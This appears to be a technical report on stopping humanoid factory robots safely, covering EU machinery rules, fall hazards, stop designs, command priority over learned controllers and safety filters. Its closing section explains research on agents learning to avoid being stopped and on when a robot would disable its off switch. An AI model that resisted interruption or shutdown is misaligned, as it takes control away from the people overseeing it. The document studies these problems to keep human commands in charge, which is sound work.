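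Mass cancels out of the formulas for speed and time, so a heavier robot falls no faster but carries more energy. For Digit 5, which is 1.81 m tall and weighs 129 kg, the same formulas give a speed of 7.3 m/s and an energy of about 1,150 joules.

Unlike a rigid rod, a real robot usually folds at its unpowered knees, so its head lands closer to its feet and more slowly. The fall is worse if the robot is holding a panel out in front, which moves its centre of mass forward, or if it trips while walking. A robot that trips at 1 m/s is already rotating, which shortens the fall in the rigid-rod model to about three quarters of a second.

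There is no accepted limit to compare these numbers with. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 sets limits for contact between people and collaborative robots, but Prather and Keller note that it was written for arms on fixed or stable bases and that the equivalent limits for humanoids are unknown. For now, a designer should assume that nobody can be allowed where a humanoid could fall on them.

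### Reading the stop clauses together

Five clauses in Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation apply to stopping a robot that has to balance. They were written for machines that can stand still without actively balancing, and each is harder for a two-legged robot to meet.

| Clause | Requirement | Difficulty for a legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2.4.1, normal stop | Once the machine or its hazardous functions have stopped, the energy supply to the actuators concerned must be cut | The same motors keep the robot upright |
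| 1.2.4.2, operational stop | If operation requires a stop with the power on, the stopped condition must be monitored and maintained | Monitoring can detect a loss of balance without being able to prevent it |
| 1.2.4.3, emergency stop | The device must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible, "without creating additional risks" | The quickest stop can make the robot fall |
| 1.2.6, failure of power or connection | The failure must not lead to a hazardous situation, and no piece that the machine holds may fall | A dead battery has the same effect as an immediate power cut |
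| 1.3.1, stability | The machine must be stable enough to avoid overturning or falling, or have anchorage | The robot's stability depends on a working controller |

A balancing robot can meet both 1.2.4.1, which requires a power cut, and 1.3.1, which forbids a fall, if it gets into a posture that it can hold without power before the power is cut. The manufacturer does not have to cut the energy until the hazardous functions have stopped, and a robot that can still topple has arguably not finished stopping.

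The emergency stop clause allows the device to trigger "safeguard movements" where necessary, so a robot that crouches when someone presses the button can still comply. The clause also exempts machines in which an emergency stop would not lessen the risk. A humanoid's manufacturer could hardly rely on that exemption, because stopping the arms reduces the risk to people's hands even if the legs have to keep working.

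Clause 1.2.4.2 allows a stop with the power on only "for operational reasons", such as waiting for the next rack of panels. A person walking into the cell is a safety reason, so a buyer should be sceptical of a supplier who offers an operational stop for that case.

Clause 1.2.6 is the hardest to satisfy. It covers unplanned interruptions of the power supply, such as a battery connector failing mid-step. Software can then lower the robot only if the robot has a second source of energy. The clause also applies to the load, so a gripper that opens when its power fails would not comply. A hand that stays closed without power keeps hold of the panel, but the panel can still fall with the robot.

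Under section 3.3.3 of the regulation, clause 1.2.4 does not apply to the "travelling function". While the robot walks, the manufacturer must instead make sure that it can slow down, stop and stay put safely under all the loads, speeds and floor conditions it is meant for. Where safety requires it, the robot must also have a parking device and an independent emergency device in case the main one fails or loses its energy supply. A humanoid may turn, step and lower a panel in one continuous movement, and after an accident it could be disputed which part of that was travelling. It is therefore simpler to specify one stop that meets both sets of requirements. Clauses 1.2.6 and 1.3.1 apply whether or not the robot is travelling.

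Two more requirements belong in the specification. Under 1.2.4.4, the stop must also halt connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running, which at the welding fixture means the welding arms. The instructions for use must describe the conditions in which the machine is stable, including during testing and foreseeable breakdowns, and how to rescue a person quickly and gently. A buyer can check these instructions before signing. If they do not explain how to lift the robot off someone, the supplier has probably not fully considered what happens when it falls.

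### Six designs and how each can fail

**Balanced hold.** The robot stops walking, brings both feet to the floor and stands still with its motors on. The Siemens cell uses this design. Using synchronised video, Ding and colleagues measured stopping times of 0.3 to 1.0 seconds for a Unitree G1, a small humanoid. They also cut the radio link between the safety controller and the robot in four ways, three times each. The robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all twelve trials, without toppling. This shows that the design works in principle, but twelve successes in twelve trials are still compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The team left the reliability of the stop and its full stopping-distance curve to a later study.

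Stopping time varies partly because of the gait. The robot can slow quickly with both feet down, but in mid-step it generally has to place the swinging foot before it can hold still, so the designer must plan for this slower case. Braking harder helps only up to a point, because an abrupt halt can push the robot further off balance than its controller can correct.

The main weakness is that the robot can still fall at any time after it stops, because of a software fault, a lost sensor signal, a motor at its limit or a push from a co-worker. The stop category is also a problem. Ding and colleagues say tentatively that their stop resembles category 1, but unless something later cuts the power, it looks more like category 2, which cannot serve as an emergency stop.

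A balanced hold can also fail while the robot is moving into it. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a G1 take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another area and release it. They replayed moments from this task in simulation and triggered a stop at each one, which moved the robot to a standing pose with its arms in a fixed position. When they sampled the moments evenly, about 28 per cent of the stops ended in a fall or a collision. Most failures came during picking and placing, when the legs stood still but the arms hit something on their way to the stop pose. The team had trained the stop movement without any knowledge of the surroundings, so the 28 per cent applies only to that movement in that cell. It is still a useful warning, because a supplier could easily demonstrate a generic stop pose in an empty hall and then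 deliver it to a plant full of racks.

Sun and colleagues then trained a neural network to recognise moments when the stop would fail, so that the robot could stop before reaching them. In five new runs on the real robot, the network recognised 94.1 per cent of the unsafe moments but only 70.0 per cent of the safe ones, which implies many needless stops. In simulation, it also did worse on a floor with more grip. High friction made the feet stick and the body tip over them, which raised the share of unsafe moments from 30.5 to 36.8 per cent, and the network's recognition of these moments fell from 88.8 to 74.7 per cent.

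The team goes too far in claiming that a stricter setting satisfies SIL 2, a grade on a reliability scale that engineers use alongside performance levels. The setting recognises over 99 per cent of unsafe moments in simulation. But for a function in constant use, SIL 2 limits dangerous failures per hour, and a percentage of correctly classified moments does not convert into such a rate. The grade also covers the hardware and the development process, which the study did not assess.

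Sometimes a robot cannot stop without falling, for instance during a fast run or a sharp turn. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) therefore treats the stop command as a choice between trying to stop upright and falling in a controlled way. In simulation, its G1 robot stopped successfully in 96.4 per cent of 179,650 starts taken from recorded movements outside its training data, and failed in about 6,500. When the system judged a stop feasible, it was right 99.78 per cent of the time, but it misjudged 3.89 per cent of infeasible stops as feasible. Factories can avoid many infeasible stops simply by limiting the robot's speed.

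In a **controlled crouch or sit**, the robot stops, lowers itself onto its knees, a seat or a dock, and then loses power. This is a category 1 stop, and it leaves the robot nearly fail-passive, but it takes longer and needs working legs throughout. A seized knee can prevent the crouch, and so can a power failure unless the robot stores enough energy for one descent. Folding thighs and calves can also trap fingers, and the robot has to put the panel down before it lowers its hands. The supplier should demonstrate the crouch with the heaviest load, on the real floor, and from the middle of a step.

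Mint reports that, according to Neura Robotics founder David Reger, the German company's 80 kg biped 4NE1 tries to recover its balance when it detects a failed knee and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. Such a robot would endanger a much smaller area than one that fell like a rigid rod. But Reger was describing the design intention, and a buyer would need measurements of how often the robot lands within its own footprint, including when someone pushes it sideways or it is carrying a panel.

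Research on falling supports the idea that a controlled fall is gentler than a passive one. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared controlled falls of a G1 with a collapse at zero motor torque. The passive collapse produced the highest accelerations and joint forces, with several impact peaks above 400 newtons. *SafeFall* (2025) combines a network that predicts falls with one that takes over when a fall is inevitable. On a G1 it reduced peak contact forces by 68.3 per cent and joint torques by 78.4 per cent compared with unprotected falls, and the predictor had a false alarm rate of 0.06 per cent. Both methods were designed to protect the robot. These results do not show that the fall is safe for people, because a fall that spares the robot's head and hips might still drive its elbow into someone's shin.

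**Tether or support frame.** A cable from an overhead gantry holds the robot when its legs give way. This directly fits clause 1.3.1, which calls for anchorage where a machine's shape does not offer enough stability. It suits commissioning, repairs and a fixed station, but a gantry that covers the whole route from rack to fixture removes much of the reason for using legs. The cable can also snag on a panel, and slack in it lets the robot swing. Prather and Keller mention gantries and airbags as additional protection in hazardous areas.

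Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics into a wheeled base, and its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told the reporter that the robot "will not fall". That is probably right for an ordinary power cut on a flat floor, but a heavy panel held at arm's length, a ramp or a collision can still tip a wheeled machine. Existing safety standards for mobile robots cover loads that are too heavy or too far out. When the power goes off, the brakes have to engage and the grippers have to keep holding.

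A fence keeps people out of the area where the robot could fall, without changing how the robot stops. It works even when every controller fails, but it doesn't protect someone who goes inside to straighten a panel. If the robot is standing in a balanced hold at that point, the person's safety depends entirely on the design of the stop.

A wheeled robot that stands without power and keeps its grip can satisfy all five clauses with a conventional stop. A legged robot can plausibly do so if it crouches before the power cut, carries an energy reserve for the descent and has hands that hold without power. A tethered one can too, within reach of its frame. A balanced hold alone fails 1.2.4.1 because the energy stays on. Folding meets 1.3.1 only on a generous reading, and a fence does not make the robot itself more stable, so both rely on the regulation's allowance for the state of the art.

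The regulation also requires the manufacturer to remove hazards by design where possible, then add protective devices, and only then warn people about what remains. If a task needs no steps or stairs, the manufacturer should be able to justify giving the robot legs.

### How far away people have to be

A light curtain protects people only if the robot becomes harmless before they reach it. ISO 13855, the standard on placing such devices, gives the distance from the curtain to the hazard as S = K × T + C, where K is the speed of the approaching person, T is the total time until the hazard ends, and C allows for how far a hand or arm can get through before the curtain reacts. If the robot can fall, the designer also has to add R, the distance it can cover when it topples, so the curtain has to stand K × T + C + R from the robot's feet.

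The following example uses the 1.63 m robot and these assumptions:

- The person walks straight at the robot at 1.6 m/s and does not slow down.
- The curtain detects objects 30 mm wide, which gives C = 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm.
- Detection and signalling take 0.27 seconds. This is the sum of the largest values in the Siemens timing budget, including 192 milliseconds that the radio link may take before a timer forces a stop. Ding and colleagues' own worst case of 1.1 seconds for the whole stop uses a normal radio delay of at most 39 milliseconds.
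- A legged stop takes another 1.0 second, the longest time measured on the G1. A heavier robot may well need longer.
- The crouch adds 2 seconds, the wheeled base needs 0.5 seconds to brake, and a folding robot comes down in 1 second within 0.8 m of its feet. These are guesses that a supplier would have to replace with measurements.
- A robot that can topple reaches as far as its own height. One that cannot topple reaches 0.7 m with its arms.
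- The robot stands still when the person crosses the curtain.

| Design | T in seconds | R in metres | Distance from curtain to robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate power cut, rigid fall | 1.67 | 1.63 | 4.4 m |
| Balanced hold that never fails | 1.27 | 0.7 | 2.9 m |
| Crouch, then power cut | 3.27 | 1.63 | 7.0 m |
| Folding onto itself | 1.27 | 0.8 | 3.0 m |
| Support frame | 1.27 | 0.7 | 2.9 m |
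| Wheeled base | 0.77 | 0.7 | 2.1 m |
| Fence with a locked gate | does not apply | 1.63 | 1.6 m plus the overhang of the load |

The 2.9 m distance for the balanced hold is misleading. The formula assumes that the hazard is over after time T, but a robot in a balanced hold can still fall ten seconds later, when the person is standing next to it. Unless the balance controller has been shown to be reliable, no curtain distance is large enough. The appealing design, in which the robot freezes upright when someone comes in, therefore depends more than the others on unproven software for its safety.

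The crouch leaves the robot in a much better state, but it takes so long that in any cell of normal size a walking person would reach the robot before it finished. Most body shops can't leave seven metres of floor empty on the open side. A locked gate solves this by making the person wait outside for about three seconds. The European Union requires a lock on a movable guard if someone could otherwise reach the danger zone before the risk has ended. The gate should open only when the robot is down and its power is off.

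An immediate power cut needs less distance than the crouch, but this helps only people who are still outside the cell. A technician already inside takes the full 530 joules, and the panel flies from wherever the hands let go of it.

If the robot is walking towards the curtain at 0.5 m/s, it can travel up to another 0.64 m while stopping, so a curtain positioned for a stationary robot will be too close. Ding and colleagues deal with this by limiting the robot's speed and the points it may walk to. Prather and Keller sketch a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, stretched in the direction of its movement. When a person enters the zone, the robot takes a nearly motionless stance from which it would fall away from that person. They offer this as an illustration and expressly do not recommend requiring it. Falling in a chosen direction would also need separate testing, since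 a robot that can still control how it falls has not completely failed.

### Exit plans for each phase of the task

A robot also often has to stop when nobody is in danger and nothing is broken, because it no longer has permission to continue. For example, the shift lead may cancel the job because the rack holds panels for the wrong model, the approval for a software version may expire, or the welding line may have no more capacity.

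Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, separates this withdrawal of authority from faults and hazards, and argues that a safe action can still be unauthorised. In the panel task, if the robot is carrying a wrong panel when the shift lead withdraws permission, putting the panel on the fixture would be physically safe, but it is what the shift lead wants to prevent. Freezing with the panel in mid-air is no better, because stopping a physical action halfway has consequences.

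The three situations call for different responses because different things are scarce:

- When a person is in danger, time is scarce. The robot should stop by the shortest safe route, and the panel comes second unless dropping it would hurt someone.
- After a fault, the robot's abilities are scarce. The exit must not depend on the part that failed. A robot with a broken palm camera may still be able to walk to its dock, while one with a failing balance sensor should go down where it is.
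- When someone withdraws permission, there is enough time and the robot can still do everything. What has run out is the authority to act, so the integrator has to decide in advance which few movements remain allowed.

An *exit plan* lists those movements for each phase of the task. An integrator might write this plan for the route from rack to fixture. The middle column lists the movements if permission is withdrawn, and the right-hand column shows what staff would have to clear up after a protective stop at the same moment.

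| Phase | Exit when permission is withdrawn | What a protective stop leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the rack with empty hands | Finish the step, walk to the dock, sit, cut the power | A robot in the aisle with nothing in its hands |
| Hands on the panel, panel still on the rack | Open the hands, pull them back the way they came, step away, go to the dock | Hands around a panel that the rack still supports |
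| Carrying the panel | Take it to a marked set-down stand next to the route, release it there, go to the dock | A robot holding a panel with sharp edges in mid-air |
| Lowering the panel, no contact with the fixture yet | Lift it clear, take it to the set-down stand | A panel above the fixture that will come down if the robot does |
| Panel partly seated on the fixture | Finish seating it, release it, block the welding arms, go to the dock | A panel on the lip of the fixture |
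| Panel released, hands still near the fixture | Pull the hands back the way they came, go to the dock | A correctly placed panel with a robot leaning over it |

The set-down stand is probably the cheapest safety device in the cell. Without it, the robot can put a panel down only on the rack or the fixture, and it may have no clear path back to the rack. The stand also keeps interrupted parts separate from good ones, so that nobody later welds a panel that the robot may have bent.

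In the fifth row, the robot finishes the movement, even though this looks like carrying on with the cancelled job, because lifting a half-seated panel again would create new contact forces and could cause a jam. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, the risk was highest during picking and placing. Seating the panel takes a second and does no harm as long as the welding arms stay blocked. The integrator should define exactly where the phase begins, for example when the first locating pin enters its hole, because otherwise the learned controller could treat any panel near the fixture as partly seated.

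Hands should retreat along the path they took to reach the panel, because that path was clear a moment earlier and normally still is. Most of the failed stops in Sun and colleagues' study came from arms that moved straight to a fixed pose without avoiding obstacles.

A plant's automation may already have some exits. Gill-Lakhowal points to PackML, a common set of machine states for packaging lines; ISA-88, a standard for batch processes; the positions that valves and actuators take when they lose power; and the safety functions. He recommends checking what each one covers. A machine state such as "holding" or "aborting" signals the rest of the line not to send more parts, but an integrator still has to decide what happens to the panel in the robot's hands.

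Exit plans also need an order of priority. If someone walks in while the robot is carrying the cancelled panel to the stand, the protective stop overrides the exit. Once the cell is empty and a person has reset the stop, the robot should resume the exit, not the original task, because resetting a stop does not restore a permission that someone else withdrew. The Machinery Regulation has a similar rule for emergency stops, where releasing the button may permit a restart but must not cause one.

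Each exit should have a time limit. Suppose carrying a panel to the stand normally takes eight seconds and the limit is fifteen. If the stand is full or a trolley is blocking it, the robot stops with the panel held low and close to its body, calls a person, and keeps its gate locked. It does not look for another solution, because a learned controller that improvises with a cancelled panel is again doing unauthorised work. The stopped robot is in a balanced hold, with all its weaknesses, so the person who answers should unload the panel from outside the fall radius, with a hoist or a hook, or wait until the robot has lowered itself and the panel together.

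## Keeping human commands above the learned controller

An exit plan is useful only if the robot follows it even while its learned controller is still producing joint targets for the cancelled job. The controller can do this without having failed, because it computes movements from camera images and an instruction, which may not show that the shift lead has withdrawn permission. Engineers therefore apply the person's command closer to the motors, where the controller's output can no longer change it.

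*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that good architecture, testing or verification alone cannot guarantee that a learned system will behave only as its developers anticipated, and recommends enforcing limits while the system runs.

### From the button to the motors

In the Siemens cell, a safety controller beside the cell issues a stop demand when a safe input module detects that the emergency stop button has been pressed. A radio message carries the demand to a program on the robot, which commands the balance controller to bring the robot to a standstill. Ding and colleagues built the part outside the robot from safety-rated components. The receiving program runs on the robot's ordinary Linux computer, which has no safety rating and also runs the software that keeps the robot upright.

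A safety controller can reliably overrule the learned software only if the two share little that could fail. If both used the robot's head camera to look for people, one smear of grease could blind them both. Sharing a processor creates a similar weakness. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original version of the switching design described below protects only against faults in the complex controller, so a crash of the shared computer could disable the safety program too. *S3A* (2012) moves the safety program to a separate chip. Halos for Robotics, a safety platform that NVIDIA (2026) announced in June, similarly has a "safety island" with its own inputs and outputs, power and clocks.

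The safety controller also needs its own way of acting on the motors. For a fixed arm, two contactors that cut the current are enough. A category 1 stop on a robot like Digit also requires some balancing software to keep running between the stop signal and the power cut.

A *watchdog* stops the robot when the signal is lost. The sender transmits a numbered message with a checksum at short intervals, and the receiver restarts a timer whenever a valid new one arrives. If the timer runs out, the receiver stops the robot, whether the cause is a dead battery in the pendant, a steel rack blocking the radio or a crashed sender. Engineers call the radio link a *black channel* because the devices at both ends do the checking, so the radio itself needs no safety certificate. A watchdog cannot detect a sender that keeps transmitting valid messages but wrongly reports that all is clear.

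With the 192-millisecond timer that Ding and colleagues used, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 31 cm before the robot begins to react to a lost link. A shorter timer reduces that distance but stops the robot more often for harmless radio gaps. Staff who deal with ten false stops a shift will ask someone to lengthen it.

When a lost link returns, the robot should stay stopped until a person resets it, because the watchdog cannot detect whether someone entered the cell while the link was down.

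Changing the file that stores a limit can also undo the limit. *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft standard from the European electrotechnical standards body CENELEC, covers accidental and malicious changes to safety software, data and connections. It would require manufacturers to protect interfaces and identify software versions. The enquiry on the draft closed in February 2026, but the standard has not yet appeared.

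### Which command wins

No published standard sets an order of priority for humanoids. An integrator could defend this one:

| Priority | Command | Who gives it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergency stop or protective stop | Anyone at a button, or a device such as the light curtain | A person checks the cell and resets it by hand |
| 2 | Withdrawal of permission, leaving only the exit plan | The shift lead | Someone with the same authority renews permission |
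| 3 | Limits on speed, force and workspace | The integrator, before start-up | An authorised and recorded change |
| 4 | Direct control during a takeover | One named person | That person hands control back |
| 5 | Movements from the learned controller | Nobody, once the task has started | Any of the above |

The person steering the robot ranks below the limits, even in a scheme meant to keep people in charge, because someone steering through a delayed camera picture can hit a colleague just as a learned controller can. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to this family of designs, counts a human pilot among the primary controllers that a backup may have to overrule.

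Sometimes a person has to override the normal limits, for instance to free a trapped hand. If this means working with a protective device disabled, the Machinery Regulation requires that selecting that mode switch off all other modes. Hazardous parts may then move only while the person holds the control, and only under reduced-risk conditions. The regulation also requires that when a machine has several control positions, using one must block the others, except for stop controls, so two technicians cannot steer the same robot at once but either can stop it.

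Human commands stay above the learned controller if any source may tighten a restriction but only an authorised person may loosen one. NVIDIA's reference design for loading trailers departs from this rule. Cameras on the building track workers and an autonomous forklift. When the system finds the loading area empty and the forklift inside the trailer, it temporarily mutes the forklift's onboard protection, which would otherwise keep mistaking the trailer walls for obstacles. A monitor restores the protection if a camera is blocked or the images look unlike the training data. Muting probably makes loading much faster, but if the learned detector misses a worker, the system can turn off the protection that might have detected him. Anyone copying the design for a humanoid should ask for evidence of how often the detector misses people before accepting the muting.

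### Limits behind the network's output

If the learned controller sends 200 targets per second and the integrator limits hand speed to 0.25 m/s, each new target can be at most 1.25 mm from the last. When the network outputs a target 10 mm away, the limiter cuts the step to 1.25 mm, regardless of what caused the jump.

A mobile robot's hand-speed limit should apply to speed over the floor. If the limiter instead caps hand speed at 0.25 m/s relative to the robot's chest and the robot walks at 0.5 m/s, the hand can approach a person at 0.75 m/s. The safety controller should also compare the limit with measured speed, because the balance controller moves the arms after the limiter has acted.

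Capping the torque in the arm joints reduces how hard a hand can press, but the same cap on the legs could make the robot fall, because a quick recovery step needs high torque. Capping arm torque also doesn't reduce the robot's momentum if it walks into someone.

### A hand and a virtual wall

A workspace limit shows how a more refined method works. Let the robot's hand move straight towards a virtual wall that it must not cross. Call the remaining distance h, in metres, and the speed towards the wall u. A *control barrier function* is a quantity like h that is positive where things are safe and zero at the boundary. The filter allows the hand to use up that distance only in proportion to how much is left:

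u ≤ γh

With γ = 2 per second, the filter passes on whichever is smaller, the network's speed or 2h. If the network keeps asking for 0.8 m/s, this happens:

| Distance left | Highest speed allowed | Speed the hand gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 m | 1.2 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.40 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.05 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

With γ = 2, the filter does not change the network's commands until the hand is 40 cm from the wall. It then slows the hand smoothly, starting at 1.6 m/s², so that in theory the hand never reaches the wall. A larger γ lets the robot work faster near the wall but requires harder braking. With γ = 8, the filter intervenes only at 10 cm and must then slow the hand at 6.4 m/s², a jolt that a robot carrying a panel also has to absorb in its legs.

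The *Simplex architecture* solves the same problem by switching between a complex, unverified controller and a simple, verified one. A decision module chooses which one runs. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the *recoverable* states as those from which the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. The decision module has to switch to the simple controller before the system leaves these states.

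If the simple controller brakes the hand at 1 m/s², it needs 0.8² / (2 × 1) = 0.32 m to stop the hand from 0.8 m/s. At every step, the decision module checks what would happen if the network kept control for one more interval and the simple controller then took over. The hand travels 4 mm in a 5-millisecond interval, so the module switches to the simple controller 0.324 m from the wall, or slightly earlier if the network could speed the hand up within the interval. The hand then brakes evenly and stops at the wall.

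The decision module may also return control to the complex controller once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes. This is reasonable after the hand has come too close to a virtual wall but would be wrong after a person has pressed stop, so the module needs to record which kind of event caused the switch.

Switching to the fallback controller early reduces productivity. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the complex controller can act freely only within the region where engineers have certified the fallback. For a mobile robot, they enlarged this region by keeping several fallback controllers and choosing among them according to the situation. The design stayed safe when they injected faults, and it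 also shielded a controller trained by imitation, the usual method for learned factory controllers.

Both methods depend on accurate, timely measurement. If a camera overestimates the distance by 5 cm, the filtered hand settles 5 cm beyond the wall. In this example, a 0.1-second delay in the distance reading is harmless, but a 0.3-second delay carries the hand nearly 5 cm past the wall before the filter pulls it back.

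Limits can also contradict one another. Suppose the hand is 10 cm from the wall and a trolley 10 cm behind it is approaching at 0.5 m/s. The wall limit allows at most 0.2 m/s forward, but the trolley limit requires at least 0.3 m/s. No speed satisfies both, so the filter has no solution. The integrator has to decide beforehand what the robot does in that case, which for a fixed arm is to stop.

### A fallback that has to balance

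*S3A* sums up the idea behind Simplex as "using simplicity to control complexity". *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the safe controller as typically carrying out simple halt procedures. A wheeled cart can halt by braking, but halting on two legs takes skilled control.

For the stop movement that Sun and colleagues trained, the equivalent of the recoverable states is the set of states from which the stop succeeds with at least a chosen probability. They consider this set intractable to calculate exactly for a full humanoid, so they estimate it in simulation. Simplex requires a proof of which states are recoverable, but a humanoid's engineers have only this estimate.

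The fallback may also not be independent. In the Siemens cell, the robot's standard walking controller carries out the stop. This works when the task software sends a bad target, because the walking controller can ignore it and stand still. But if the walking controller responds wrongly to a wet floor, no other software can keep the robot from falling. A second balance controller would help only if it differed from the first and ran on separate hardware, and even then it would have to take over a robot that was already tipping.

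Engineers could replace the trained fallback with a conventional balance controller based on equations of motion, which is far easier to read and analyse than a network. But the analysis usually relies on a simplified model of the body, and it would still have to cover slipping feet, a shifting panel and a push from outside. A more modest option is to make the fallback's task easier, for instance by lowering the walking speed.

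A buyer should therefore ask for two separate statements. The first is that a stop command reaches the robot and cuts off the learned controller's influence on the task. Suppliers can support this with a failure rate if they use safety-rated hardware throughout. The second is that the robot's body then reaches a safe state. Balancing humanoids still have no such failure rate for this, and a high grade for the first statement is not evidence for the second.

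### What suppliers claim and who has checked it

NVIDIA describes its safety island as "SIL 3 capable", meaning it could be part of a SIL 3 function if everything else in the function also qualified. The company says the testing organisations TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland have confirmed that its platform complies with the relevant safety standards, and that TÜV Rheinland has inspected the trailer-loading concept. Neither check covered a complete humanoid. Agility is using the platform to detect people around Digit and is submitting the robot's safety software to NVIDIA's inspection laboratory before outside certification.

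That laboratory is accredited, but its inspectors are NVIDIA's own experts, and they inspect products that contain NVIDIA's components. The outside certifier's later review is the more important check, particularly since NVIDIA promotes the scheme by saying its partners won't need to have the platform evaluated again. NVIDIA also shares its note on using the platform in safety applications only under a confidentiality agreement, which makes the note hard for independent engineers to examine.

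Mint quotes Amit Goel, a senior director at NVIDIA, as saying "the safety brain and the functional brain need to talk to each other often". A safety function that has information about the task can avoid unnecessary stops, but each additional exchange adds a way for a fault on one side to affect the other. A buyer should ask which messages from the functional side can loosen a safety limit.

Fort Robotics, a Philadelphia company, sells wireless devices that carry commands from a person to a machine. The certification firm exida assessed its Endpoint Controller, which receives the commands on the machine, at SIL 3, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *FORT Robotics Endpoint Controller for Wireless Safety and Control of Machines* (2023). Its newer wireless stop button also has third-party SIL 3 certification and a range of 200 metres, as Automated Warehouse's *FORT Robotics releases Wireless E-Stop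 Pro for industrial environments* reports. These outside assessments cover the components that deliver the command, and the robot maker remains responsible for what the legs do next. A person 200 metres away may also be unable to see whether it is wise to stop the robot at that moment.

*SPARK* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research framework developed at Carnegie Mellon University. One module proposes a movement without regard to safety, and the next changes it as little as possible to satisfy the safety constraints, using a barrier function or one of four other methods. Control Design's *When will humanoid robots be safe enough for the manufacturing floor?* (2025) compares running such a framework on a separate controller to using a safety PLC. The layouts are similar, but a safety PLC comes with a certified failure rate and SPARK has none.

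SPARK's model of the Unitree G1 also leaves out the legs. It represents the 29-joint robot with 17 upper-body joints plus forward, sideways and turning movements of the base. The filter therefore assumes that the legs will carry out whatever movement it commands. The model does not include a sudden sideways step to regain balance.

In SPARK's own simulations, an environmental safety score of 1 means that the robot never touched an obstacle. Moving obstacles are the case that matters near people, and with ten of them around a robot whose base was fixed, the best of the five methods scored 0.53. The barrier function scored 0.24 in that test, against 0.87 with ten stationary obstacles.

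*Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (Ghosh, Sowa and Zhang, 2026) describes an outside test of SPARK, again on a simulated G1. The team counted the time steps in which the robot overlapped an obstacle. With 5 obstacles, four of the five filters in the crowding test had no such steps. With 30, the barrier function had 106, and an older method that pushes the robot away from obstacles had 646. Noisy distance readings and delayed updates also changed which filter did best. The software repeatedly reported that it had found no solution, as in the example of the wall and the trolley, though the team did not count how often.

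Ghosh and colleagues tested a single benchmark case and ran only a few repetitions because each took hours, and their preprint has not yet been peer reviewed. Their results are enough to show that a good score in a tidy simulation does not guarantee that a filter will work well in a crowded cell, but they are too limited to recommend one filter over another.

### Learning from being stopped

All of the measures above let a person's command override the network's current output. A network that keeps learning could also come to behave in ways that give people fewer chances to stop it.

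In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong analysed how human interruptions can bias what a robot learns. In their example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors, even though nobody wanted to discourage it from fetching boxes. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if it still ends up learning the behaviour that would be best without interruptions.

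Whether that happens depends on the learning rule. Suppose a humanoid can carry panels by a short route worth 10 points or a long one worth 8. On the short route, an associate stops it half the time, and a stopped trip earns nothing. Two standard methods of *reinforcement learning*, which is learning by trial and reward, value the short route differently:

- Sarsa uses the action that actually came next, including a forced stop. It values the short route at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and switches to the long one.
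- Q-learning uses the best action available next, whatever actually happened. It values the short route at 10 and keeps it.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They extended the result to idealised agents with unlimited computing power. The proofs assume that the agent keeps exploring and that interruptions leave it enough opportunity to learn.

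In a factory, the result depends on how the log records the stop. If it records that the robot chose to continue and then earned nothing, Q-learning will also arrive at 5, so the log has to record that a person imposed the stop. Sometimes a stop should affect what the robot learns. The associate may have stopped it because the short route brings the panel too close to her colleagues. Safe interruptibility only prevents the robot from learning to avoid being stopped, so somebody still has to teach it that the route was bad.

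In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot that can disable its own off switch would have a reason to leave the switch alone. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. It tries to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

Suppose the robot estimates a 70 per cent chance that placing a doubtful panel is worth +4 to the person and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −6. Acting is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth more, 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 on average, because a person who always judges correctly has information the robot lacks and will allow only the good placements.

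The advantage of waiting shrinks when the person makes mistakes. If the person decides wrongly 40 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 2.8 − 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.96, slightly less than acting. The advantage disappears if the robot is certain that the placement is good, because it then learns nothing from the person's answer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that learns people's preferences from what they communicate. The robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational, but if the person can make mistakes, it leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences.

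The off-switch game is a poor guide to how reliable a stop should be, because a stop button should work even when the robot calculates that it should keep going. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the value of the action as a draw from a probability distribution that both players know, and no plant has such a distribution for its panels. The game is more useful as an argument against building a planner that treats its instructions as beyond doubt.

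### Which factory controllers this concerns

The concern is slight for a network that engineers trained by imitation and then froze. It copies demonstrated movements, receives no reward while working, and does not change when it is stopped. The concern is also slight for a balance controller that learned by trial and error in simulation and no longer changes.

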